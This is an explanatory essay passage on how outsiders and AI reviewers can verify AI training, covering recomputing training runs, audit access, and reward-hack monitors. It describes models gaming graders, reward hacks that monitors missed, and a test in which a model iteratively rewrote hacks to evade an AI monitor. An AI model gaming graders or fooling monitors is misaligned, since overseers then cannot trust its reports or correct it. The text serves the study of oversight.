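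The most demanding check is to recompute part of a training run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, so that a verifier could later rerun some of the training between saves. If the records are accurate, each rerun should produce weights close to the next saved set.

If we divide DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training run into 1,000 equal segments, recomputing 20 randomly chosen segments costs about $112,000. This check would have an 88% chance of catching at least one misreported segment if the developer had misreported the data for 10% of them, but only a 2% chance if it had misreported a single segment.

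Bespoke systems make recomputation harder. Fast kernels may not repeat their results exactly, so the verifier has to allow for some difference, and a small deliberate change might fit within that allowance. An auditor without the type of chip the developer used would have to run general code, which is slower and rounds differently. Reinforcement learning is even harder to recompute, because the rerun also needs working copies of the environments and graders. An auditor would need the weights of more than 40 specialist teacher models to recompute the stage in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash learned from them.

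Kernels add little to the work of an audit. An auditor who only wants to know what data a model learned from can ignore how the fifty matrix routines work, as long as they compute the right products. Special-cased data, graders and teachers add much more, because each is part of the history the auditor has to reconstruct.

### What can outsiders inspect?

People inside the companies may also know less about this history as AI does more of the work. Participants in the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues reported on expected human oversight of AI research to decline as the research became more automated. People could in principle watch the AI systems closely, but researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce. Participants expected automation to leave fewer outputs that people can read and less time to review them, with competition pushing companies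 to move fast regardless. This was an expert forecast, and nobody has measured the decline. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some components of its AI research were becoming automated but that humans remained involved.

Outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to publish. Toner and colleagues called these releases patchy and noted that the new transparency laws do not focus on how far AI research has been automated. Anthropic cut some passages from its risk report to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. It let its technical staff read the full text, and promised to show it to some external reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate.

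The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them, including where the data came from and how they selected it. The European Commission can request these documents and, when it evaluates a model, can also ask for technical access, including to source code. But the documents describe what a company believes it did, which may be mistaken. Before Anthropic noticed its error, an honest description of its training would have wrongly said that the graders did not see the model's reasoning.

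Six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

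How much these auditors can find will depend on their access. Reading policies and interviewing staff would probably not have revealed any of the grading mistakes, because the companies' policies were fine and most of the staff did not know about the mistakes. An auditor with the exact grader inputs for a few hundred random episodes could probably have found the 8% and 1.5% errors without seeing the model's weights or any secret training method. The auditor would also have needed the inventory of environments, or an automatic test that could run on all of them, to find the rarest error.

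### Can AI do the auditing?

AI reviewers already do some of this work. Anthropic uses automated monitoring to look for reward hacks in its training episodes. In Anthropic's test on a set of realistic hacks, a key component of this system detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. AI can also look for problems that nobody has described in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has reasoning models study how users respond to an answer to detect that something went wrong and work out what it was.

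Anthropic's monitor did not reliably flag hacks in which a model completed only the part of a task that the grader would check, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It also missed a hack because the instructions in that episode described the behavior as permissible. A second run of the same monitor would probably miss most of these hacks too.

Cheap AI labor makes it easy to add reviewers, but a company gains less from each one if they all tend to overlook the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, only 0.1% of errors (0.1³) will get past all three. If they are copies of one model and overlook the same things, close to 10% may still get through.

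An AI reviewing its own code may also miss an error because the misunderstanding that caused it can make the code look correct. Models from the same company may share such misunderstandings when one has learned from another's transcripts. A model from a different company should help, though the two may have been trained on much of the same text and learned similar habits. Redwood also worries that current AI systems mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, so they are likely to miss problems like the exposed reasoning unless someone asks about them. A future system might hide such problems on purpose.

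In a harsher test, Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable hacks to make them harder for the monitor to notice. When the model had one attempt at each hack, none dropped below the threshold for a serious alarm. When it could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. But an agent that optimizes code against an AI reviewer's comments would be in much the same position as the model in this test.

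Mechanical checks avoid some of these problems. The result of the test that swaps a model's reasoning does not depend on anyone's opinion of the code, just as a proof checker's result does not depend on who wrote the proof. AI can write such checks cheaply and run them on every environment, and a person only has to understand the check.

Companies can also plant known errors to measure how often their reviewers miss the same ones. If two reviewers each miss 10 out of 100 planted errors, and their misses are independent, they should have about one missed error in common. If they have eight in common, the second reviewer catches only two errors that the first missed. But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its environments for graders that a model could exploit and for instructions that did not match the reward. It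 found and fixed many problems, but missed the error that let graders read the model's reasoning.
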